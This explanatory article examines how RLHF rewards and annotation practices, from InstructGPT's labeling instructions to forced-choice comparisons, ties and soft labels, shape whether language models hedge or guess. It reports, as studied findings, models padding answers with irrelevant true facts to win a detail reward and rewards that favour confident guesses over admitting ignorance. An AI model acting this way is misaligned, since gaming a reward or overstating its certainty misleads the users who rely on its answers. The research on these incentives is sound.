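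Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with different rewards. An automated checker counted the correct claims (F) and all claims (T) in each answer. The precision reward was F/(T + 1), the detail reward increased with F, and the relevance reward went to answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
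|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding a reward for detail led the model to add true statements that had little to do with the question, but did not make it less accurate. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Detail is therefore less likely to reduce accuracy when someone checks the claims, but counting correct facts doesn't measure whether the answer is useful.

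The precision reward also shows when guessing pays in a long answer. Adding a claim with probability p of being right changes the expected score from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an improvement only if

p > F / (T + 1)

A model that has stated five correct facts and nothing else should add a sixth only if that fact has more than a 5/6 (83%) chance of being right. This discourages padding like that in the biography example. But if the model knows nothing about the person, F and T are both zero, and the threshold is also zero, as it is in any scheme that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

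## InstructGPT: labelers told to reward humility

OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, whereas Google's specificity label and COCO's eight-word minimum both discourage a short admission of ignorance. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, but it also hedged on questions with fairly obvious answers.

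### The labelers

OpenAI chose its roughly 40 contractors with a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs by quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its researchers. Applicants also said which topics and cultural groups they could judge. None of the criteria specifically concerned factual accuracy or the expression of uncertainty.

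The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to check the results without taking the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each comparison, so if some labelers liked hedged answers more than others did, the difference would rarely have been visible in the data.

### Different priorities for training and testing

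In their published instructions, Ouyang and colleagues ask labelers to judge whether outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. A helpful one follows the user's intention, asks for clarification if the request is too confusing, and is not "overly long or rambling". Labelers were apparently under no pressure to write at length, since half of the example answers were 18 tokens or shorter for labeler-written prompts and 39 tokens or shorter for customers' prompts.

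One of the published examples is a warning against false uncertainty. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should say that she never did, rather than "It's not totally clear".

Labelers, however, used these instructions to judge finished models in the final evaluations, not to produce the training data. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's public code repository, links to this document and to one on labeling toxic text, but lists no instructions for the training labels. The instructions also changed during the project.

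InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one reply guesses at the name of a company's founder and another admits to not knowing it. A labeler who puts helpfulness first may well prefer the guess. Under the final instructions, a labeler should usually prefer the admission, and should choose the guess only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

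The reward model learned only from the training labels, so the published instructions, which put truth first, don't show that InstructGPT was trained to do the same. The instruction to reward humility may have offset some of the emphasis on helpfulness. However, the excerpt printed with the results doesn't include that instruction, so it is unclear how strongly OpenAI worded it or whether it said when humility was appropriate.

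### Permission to skip

OpenAI told labelers to skip evaluations outside their expertise. This instruction appears in a footnote about languages other than English, which adds that labelers sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Labelers were also supposed to skip prompts when the task was very unclear, and their screen had a "Skip" button.

Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), based partly on InstructGPT's instructions, similarly tells raters unfamiliar with a topic to do some light research or "feel free to skip the task". Google later withdrew similar permission from some of its raters.

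Skipping keeps uninformed ratings out of the data, but it also changes which questions remain. If labelers skip subjects they don't understand, they will apply a rule about humility mostly to questions they can answer themselves, where a good reply often needs no hedge. The reward model's training data would then include few examples from the obscure subjects where admitting ignorance matters most. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how often labelers skipped or what they skipped, so the size of this effect is unknown.

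### Fewer inventions

On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the reply should use only information in the prompt, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. The two models differed in all of their fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the instruction about humility.

Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. They gave the models six example questions with answers. In one version of the test, they also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain.

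Automatic graders scored whether each answer was true, and whether it was both true and informative. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The table shows results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. "RLHF only" is a version of InstructGPT trained without the extra pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to protect the model's other abilities.

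| Model | Told it could reply "I have no comment" | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| | Yes | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT | No | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| | Yes | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| RLHF only | No | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| | Yes | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructGPT | No | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| | Yes | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

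These scores are rough because the automatic graders overstated the gains from RLHF, as two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out. Human graders also found InstructGPT more truthful and informative than GPT-3, though Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement small.

Without the added instruction, the models trained with RLHF almost never gave an uninformative answer, whereas the SFT model did so about a quarter of the time. So the reward model did not make the models decline more often by default, whatever it had learned about humility. A reply can hedge heavily without abstaining, because it can express a great deal of doubt and still offer an answer.

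The option to say "I have no comment" worked fairly well for the RLHF-only model. Its uninformative answers rose by about 35 percentage points, while its true and informative answers fell by 16 and its untrue ones by 19. Three-quarters of its answers had been true and informative, so if it had withheld answers at random, it would have lost about 27 points of them. Its abstentions therefore depended partly on whether it had a good answer.

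The same wording backfired for InstructGPT itself, raising its untrue answers from 28.8% to 39.0%. When the prompt included the instruction but not the six example questions, 18.5% of its answers were untrue. How readily a model abstains can evidently depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to its knowledge.

InstructGPT did not improve on SQuAD 2.0 either, although the prompt included an instruction to answer "Not in background" if the passage lacked the answer. Without worked examples, GPT-3 had an F1 of 64.3, InstructGPT 59.9 and the RLHF-only version 43.7. These scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions, and F1 also penalizes wordy answers, so the drop does not necessarily mean the models had become worse at detecting a missing answer.

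### The cannonball and the pumpkin

InstructGPT's best-known hedge is its answer to a question about firing a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was "no way to accurately predict what will happen" because too many factors were involved. After listing several, it said the cannonball might knock the pumpkin to the ground, crack it or obliterate it. Ouyang and colleagues comment that the pumpkin would probably explode.

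The answer is nearly 100 words long, and some of the uncertainties it lists make no sense. One of the supposedly unpredictable factors is the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at the moment of impact, which is zero. Another is what the pumpkin is made of. The answer sounds careful but doesn't identify anything that was really in doubt.

GPT-3 gave a worse answer, that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and the cannonball would bounce off. A user would learn more from InstructGPT's reply, which includes the right outcome among its three possibilities.

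Two other published replies begin similarly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was "no clear answer", then described what "some experts" believed about the benefits. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it wrote that there was "no guaranteed way" because every store is different, then gave advice. The sock answer shows particularly clearly that hedging can fail to prevent invention, since it sounds cautious while attributing made-up theories to experts.

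OpenAI's researchers picked these prompts to illustrate particular behaviors, so three similar openings do not show how common the habit was. Labelers had a box to tick for hallucination but none for unnecessary hedging, and the results include no count of it. A November 2022 summary of a talk by Ouyang still listed inappropriate hedging among InstructGPT's odd behaviors (Scale AI, 2022).

### A suspected cause

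Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the labeling instructions were partly responsible for the model's hedging. They reasoned that labelers told to reward humility may have favored hedged replies, and that the reward model then learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, which would have required training a second model on labels collected without the instruction.

The explanation is plausible, because a reward model can learn that hedging is good without learning when it is good. Suppose labelers compare hedged replies with plain ones. Half of the questions are truly uncertain, and labelers choose the hedged reply 90% of the time. The other half have a clear answer, and they choose it only 40% of the time. A reward model that recognizes hedges but can't tell the two kinds of question apart will learn the average preference, which is 65%. In the reward model's formula, this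 corresponds to a bonus for hedging of

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

RLHF would then encourage the model to hedge on every question, even though labelers preferred plain answers when the question was clear. With these percentages, hedging increases the average reward as long as more than a fifth of the questions are uncertain.

A real reward model can probably distinguish some uncertain questions from clear ones. But judging the question perfectly would still not be enough, because the right amount of hedging also depends on what the model being trained knows. Labelers see only that model's reply, and "I'm not sure" looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or had no idea, so they may reward the phrase in both cases. Kang and colleagues' scattered "I don't know" labels had a similar flaw. A model trained on them learned how often to abstain but not on which questions.

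Other causes could have produced the same habit. Labelers may have liked cautious replies without being told to, or may have written hedged example answers for SFT. Some hedging could also have come from GPT-3's pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues believed they could greatly reduce the hedging by having people search for prompts that triggered it and adding labeled examples to the training data. They also called for research on "the exact effect of different instruction sets and interface designs" on labelers' data and on the resulting model.

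The case weakens any simple argument that OpenAI could cure overconfidence by telling labelers to favor hedges. A model that hedges on everything may be less overconfident on average, but its hedges don't help users decide which answers to trust. It would be more useful if labelers rewarded doubt where it is warranted and marked it down elsewhere, but they can do this only if they know the answer or can look it up.

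### OpenAI's later rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's current rules on uncertainty are in its Model Spec, which it last revised on August 18, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. InstructGPT answered one such question by explaining the benefits of eating socks.

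OpenAI's Model Spec has addressed uncertainty since its first version in 2024. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, includes "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviors. OpenAI said at the time that it intended the Spec to guide researchers and the AI trainers who work on RLHF, so it can serve as an annotation guideline as well as a public statement.

The rule about expressing uncertainty ranks fairly low. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version, while the rules against lying and factual errors are at the higher "user" level. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that a model can depart from a guideline if the context merely implies that it should, but needs an explicit instruction to depart from a user-level default such as truthfulness. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalization and other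 customization must not override anything above the guideline level. If the uncertainty rule has kept its rank, a user who asks for a brisk, confident style might get fewer hedges but should not get more false statements.

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI doubts that explicit rules can capture everything important about a model's behavior. It lists "communicating uncertainty well" among the broader skills that will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous. It also describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

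User feedback also influences hedging. Earlier that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, in response to complaints about tone and conversational flow. According to the release notes, the update reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing."

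## Comparisons in which one answer must win

InstructGPT's labelers could call two replies a tie. Many other projects use forced choice, with no option for a tie or for "I can't judge this". A guess then looks the same in the data as a choice an annotator made after checking the facts.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually convert choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B with probability

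P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This equals σ(r_A − r_B), the probability in InstructGPT's training formula. Rearranging it shows that the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

r_A − r_B = ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

If annotators choose A twice as often as B, the gap is ln 2, or 0.69. If they choose each equally often, the gap is zero. A gap of zero could mean that half of them firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that all of them are choosing at random.

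Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies about an obscure subject. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 cannot tell. The gap between the two replies' scores depends on how the 40 undecided annotators are handled.

| The 40 undecided annotators | Votes for A | Votes for B | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are left out | 40 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Toss coins | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| All pick the more confident reply, which is A | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
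| All pick the more confident reply, which is B | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |

If undecided annotators choose by coin toss, A's lead shrinks but, on average, never reverses. If they follow a shared cue, A's lead can double or B can win, even though twice as many annotators with an opinion preferred A to B. Forcing a choice therefore makes the preference harder to detect, but it biases the result toward one kind of reply only if the undecided annotators share a cue.

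Real projects rarely collect 100 votes on one pair, so a reward model has to pool votes from many similar pairs. The same arithmetic applies to the pooled votes.

### What annotators can do when they cannot tell

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and marked how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest available preference, weighted the rest equally, and included no ties.

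An undecided worker still had to pick a side, but could keep the guess out of the data by marking the preference as weak. This worked only when workers noticed they were guessing. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, and a worker impressed by such a reply could mark a strong preference for it.

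Meta kept weak preferences in the training data for the reward models behind its Llama 2 chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, in which annotators picked a winner and then labeled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators could not use the last label to abstain, because they had already picked a winner. The label also did not distinguish annotators who found two replies almost equally good from those who did not know enough to compare them.

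Meta used the labels to adjust the training loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The margin m was larger for clearer preferences, so training pushed the scores further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference. But even with a margin of zero, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises above the loser's, so an "unsure" choice still counted as a win.

Meta then tested how often its reward models predicted the annotators' choices. The table gives each model's accuracy on the kind of comparison it specialized in.

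| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

The reward models' accuracy on the weakest choices was close to the 50% expected if annotators had chosen at random. If most of these annotators had followed an obvious cue, such as a confident tone, the reward models could have learned it and predicted their choices much better. The figures suggest that forcing a choice mostly added noise to Llama 2's data. They do not rule out that annotators followed a shared cue on harder questions, because the label for the weakest choices also covered pairs whose replies barely differed in tone or anything else.

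For its next generation of models, Meta renamed the weakest label "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. It trained only on choices marked "better" or "significantly better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reports that Meta also removed the margin because its benefit diminished at larger scale. According to the book, the most common practice is to reduce every graded preference to a winner and a loser. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), for example, treated the roughly 18% of choices that were only "slightly better" like the rest.

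Other guidelines let annotators decline to pick a winner but discourage it. *Aya Model* (2024) includes instructions that allow ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators reject both replies if neither followed the instructions or gave a correct answer, but required a choice if both were acceptable. HelpSteer3's annotators also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, starting by saying that one reply was better than the other. They were also told to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that", which people often use to signal doubt.

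### What the choices cannot reveal

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens when annotators would call some pairs a tie but have to choose. They used an older extension of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter θ, which is at least 1:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B))

Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Larger values of θ make ties more likely, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary model without ties.

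Let D be the true score gap, r_A − r_B. If undecided annotators choose at random, a reward model trained on their forced choices learns

D + ln [(2θ + (1 + θ²)·e^(−D)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ·e^(−D))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to D, so the learned preference is too weak. The error is at most ln [(1 + θ²) / 2θ].

In the example with 100 annotators, the split of 40, 20 and 40 corresponds to θ ≈ 2.45 and a true gap of about 0.49. Coin tosses give 0.41, which is about 0.08 too low, and leaving out the undecided annotators gives 0.69, which is about 0.20 too high. By this model's standard, dropping ties distorts the strength of a preference more than forcing people to guess.

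How much the strength of a preference matters depends on the next stage of training. If RLHF fully optimizes the reward, it multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With β = 0.1, the true gap multiplies the odds by about 135 and the coin-toss gap by 58, so the model strongly favors A either way. The gap of −0.41, which results when all the undecided annotators pick a confident B, divides the odds by 58 instead. Getting the direction of a preference wrong is therefore much more serious than getting its strength wrong.

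Liu and colleagues also looked for likely ties in Anthropic's published data, using the average scores of ten reward models that other researchers had trained on it. In one example, a user wanted to set up an outdoor running routine. One reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program. Their average scores differed by only 0.0027, but the dataset records a winner. Fine-tuning that took ties into account beat ordinary fine-tuning in their experiments, although language models, not people, had labeled the ties. The tie in the running routine example is also between two similar replies, while overconfidence is more likely to come from pairs in which the replies differ and the annotator cannot check them.

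A developer cannot recover the number of undecided annotators from forced choices alone, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, proved. Suppose the recorded split is 60 to 40 and undecided annotators toss coins. All of these groups would produce it:

| Prefer A | Prefer B | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 |

Collecting more forced choices makes the 60/40 estimate more precise but does not show which group produced it. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Zhang, Meng and colleagues could estimate the probability of a tie well when the simulated raters could report one. When the raters had to pick a winner, the estimate stayed about 0.1 too low no matter how much data was collected. The proof also covers undecided annotators who lean toward one side. Without other information, a developer who sees an 80/20 split cannot tell a strong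 preference from a mild preference combined with a shared cue.

Asking the same person twice provides some of that information, because someone who guesses will often choose differently the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot replies written with and without access to their personal details, and included an "about the same" option. Participants chose that option in 148 of 821 judgments. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so these people were not necessarily guessing, but their weak preferences were unreliable. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

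### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied the same problem since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

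Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgments used in RLHF may be non-attitudes. They examined people's 0-to-100 ratings of chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset and of how harmful prompts are in the PluriHarms dataset. When the same person had rated two very similar items, they counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

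The high PRISM median overstates how inconsistent the data is. Only 19.9% of all similar pairs were inconsistent, so the median probably reflects people who had rated few such pairs. Still, some inconsistencies were extreme. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as non-attitudes, including this one. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had formed on the spot, depending on what they happened to notice.

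In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors do not cancel out. However, random answers could explain part of the difference, because they average about 50 on this scale and would pull down the ratings of clearly harmful prompts. The difference is therefore not strong evidence that the annotators shared a cue.

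The study's data also differ from forced-choice comparisons because they are ratings of single items, many of them about values. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have more stable preferences when one of two replies is clearly better. They did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

Undecided annotators may all favor the more confident answer, since raters tend to mark hedged answers down even without instructions to do so. Anthropic's preference model (its name for a reward model) made errors that fit this explanation. On a separate set of paired replies, it picked the better one 86% of the time. In each of its three most confident errors, it rejected a reply that admitted ignorance in favor of a polished but misleading one. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The model preferred a fluent explanation that gave the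 total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, over a reply that said "I don't know" and suggested a web search.

These examples are unusual. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading election reply themselves, whereas the preference model had learned only from replies written by models. The workers had looked for helpfulness as well as honesty, and "I don't know" does not help much with such a common question. But the errors show why a reward model needs to do more than predict annotators' choices accurately. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. The gap between two replies' scores accurately predicted how often workers chose the higher-scoring one, but this calibration does not measure how often the chosen reply was true.

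### When guessing costs little

Forced answers may do little harm on average. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people with several priorities that could conflict, such as helping the youngest or the sickest. A program asked each simulated person to choose between pairs of candidates for a scarce resource, estimated the person's priorities, and then picked from groups of five candidates on the person's behalf. The program assumed the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, but when the simulated people were torn or indifferent, they instead used one of three methods to decide. The table shows how much of the available benefit the program's choices lost as a result.

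| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favored one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Coin tosses added noise to the estimated priorities but did not bias them in either of the two directions Flanigan and Si checked. Picking similar candidates biased the estimates toward the person's own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs and caused the largest losses. This agrees with the example of the 100 annotators, where a cue did more damage than coin tosses.

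The small average losses suggest that forced choice does not ruin preference data in general, but the worst case may matter more for overconfidence. Few user questions are about obscure subjects, but these are the questions on which annotators are most likely to be undecided and a model is most likely to invent an answer.

In a second simulation, people could report that they were undecided, and the program learned from those reports. At a moderate level of indecision, its error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 when people were forced to choose, even when their answers fitted the program's assumptions perfectly, and 0.34 when they reported indecision but the program discarded those answers. Discarding them loses information, because finding two options hard to separate reveals how someone weighs their priorities. Asking people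 whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing, so one "undecided" option was enough.

When people were undecided about most questions, ideal forced answers sometimes worked better than allowing "undecided" as an option. Flanigan and Si also point out that real people might choose "undecided" to save effort, and that the program selected especially informative questions. A company that collects comparisons on whatever its users ask might gain less from the option. The simulation did not involve language models.

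### An "unsure" option and soft labels

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people label images of handwritten and computer-generated digits, some of them ambiguous. For each image, people could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Each image received about six sets of answers on average.

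The researchers turned the answers into soft labels, which spread the probability over several digits. Suppose an annotator answers "yes" to 1, "unsure" to 7 and "no" to the rest. If "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", that annotator's label is two-thirds 1 and one-third 7. The image's label is the average over all its annotators. A majority label might record only "1", and a model trained on it learns to put all the probability on 1.

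Pavlovic and colleagues trained small image-recognition models on both kinds of label. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the annotators' answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. On images that annotators disagreed about, soft labels reduced one model's divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for computer-generated ones. Accuracy also rose by about 3 and 4 percentage points.

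Soft labels lowered confidence mainly where people had doubts, which is much more useful than InstructGPT's indiscriminate hedging. For the computer-generated digits, the model's average confidence fell from 73% to 61% on images that annotators disagreed about, but only from 92% to 89% on images where they were unanimous.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the "unsure" button. No group of annotators worked without it, and the results were almost the same when "unsure" counted as much as "yes". Most of the benefit apparently came from recording that an image had more than one plausible reading. The models were also tiny by current standards. The annotators could see everything they needed to judge an image, whereas someone comparing two replies about an unfamiliar medicine lacks knowledge, and a soft label can record that doubt without supplying the missing facts.

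A reward model could also learn from soft labels. An undecided annotator's vote would count as half a win for each reply, which makes the loss

−½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

When a tie counts as half a vote for each reply, the loss on that comparison is lowest if the two scores are equal. This loss is the same as the average loss when undecided annotators toss a coin, so the 100 annotators would again produce a gap of 0.41. Half-votes remove the randomness of individual guesses and prevent undecided annotators from all choosing the more confident reply. But if annotators cannot tell whether a confident answer is true and rate it as tied with an honest "I don't know", the reward model learns to score the two equally, and RLHF does not train the model to prefer the honest one.

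## Preference data in which hedged answers lose

Annotators who dislike hedged answers could affect a model in much the same way as a guideline that forbids "I don't know", by choosing the less hedged of two replies thousands of times. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias against hedging in finished models, in a reward model and in annotators' choices.

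### Before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 MMLU questions, mostly with prompts that told the model to express how certain it was. They compiled 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and 76 "strengtheners", such as "I am certain", from the replies. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of replies and weakeners in 14%. Replies with strengtheners were right only 53% of the time and replies with weakeners 32%, while random guessing would have scored 25%.

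To find out where this balance came from, they compared models at different stages of training. Of three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, one had only been pretrained, one had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and one had gone through RLHF. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between their pretrained and chat versions.

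The Llama 2 comparison cannot separate the effects of RLHF and SFT, because the chat versions had gone through both. The GPT-3 comparison isolates the effect of RLHF if OpenAI changed nothing else between releases. Even after RLHF, the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Anthropic's Claude Instant used more weakeners than strengtheners.

A model that drops its hedges can sound overconfident even if it never writes "I am certain", because people take a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on plain statements 86% of the time, on replies that expressed certainty 89%, and on replies that expressed uncertainty less than 10%.

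### A small preference and a large penalty

Zhou and colleagues next tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies built from 30 common openings.

| Opening of the reply | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's") | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Strengthener ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 | 89.4% |
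| Weakener ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The gap between plain and hedged replies is about 5.9 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means an annotator would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time.

The annotators' choices were far more balanced. In four preference datasets behind the reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so annotators chose a hedged text about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if hedging made no difference. When they compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. If that means they chose the plain text 54.5% of the time and the hedged one 45.5%, the corresponding gap in reward is only 0.18.

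Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and they too lost to plain text by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of certainty. Weakeners did lose to strengtheners by 8%, but much of the pattern would also fit a mild preference for text with neither.

The test probably explains part of the difference between the annotators and the reward model. A hedge is one feature among many in a long answer or a summary, but it makes up most of a reply like "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." It also adds little when anyone can check the answer in seconds. Annotators might have penalized these short replies heavily too, but nobody asked them to compare any. The people in the table reported whether they would rely on an answer, not which answer was better.

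The reward model may also have exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data. Singhal and colleagues found that annotators' slight preference for length became a strong one in a reward model. Replies this short may have been unlike most of the training data, which would make the scores less reliable. One of the four datasets has "Synthetic" in its title, so people may not have made all the choices.

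Even the small human preference against hedging may be a preference for accuracy. In the tests of chat models, hedged replies were wrong more often than emphatic ones. If the texts in the preference data followed the same pattern, annotators who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged replies more often. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without checking whether the texts were correct, so their figures can't distinguish a dislike of hedging from a dislike of errors.

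### Errors in a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives stronger evidence, from an experiment that varied tone on purpose. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to answer normally, to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", or to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

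| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive replies about twice as often as in cautious ones, whereas crowdworkers flagged errors more often in the cautious replies. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors, but that doesn't explain why crowdworkers flagged them more often.

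Hosking and colleagues caution that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, but the difference is large. Even if every error the crowdworkers flagged was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive replies, compared with 57% in cautious ones.

The break-even formula shows what this would do to a model's incentives. Suppose that raters give 1 point to any answer they believe, 0 to one they know is wrong, and 0.5 to "I don't know". If they miss a fraction m of the errors, guessing pays when the chance of being right is above

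(0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

If annotators miss 43% of errors, as they did in cautious replies, a guess earns more on average than admitting ignorance when its chance of being right is above about 12%. If they miss 91%, as they did in assertive replies, that threshold falls below zero, so an assertive guess always earns more on average.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies from 1 to 5, and the cautious replies scored worst. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a third group's ratings of assertiveness. But the cautious replies were also often less useful. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and gave a rough account of how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that reply down for not giving the recipe.

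The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. Cohere also used human preferences, but it fine-tuned Command on preference scores instead of using RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the models' training details are not directly comparable. The Command results do show that raters can rate a model's quality highly when it sounds less assertive.

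### Confidence stated as a number

OpenAI's charts from 2023 showed that GPT-4's multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Those answers were single letters, so raters' feelings about hedged wording can't have directly affected the test results.

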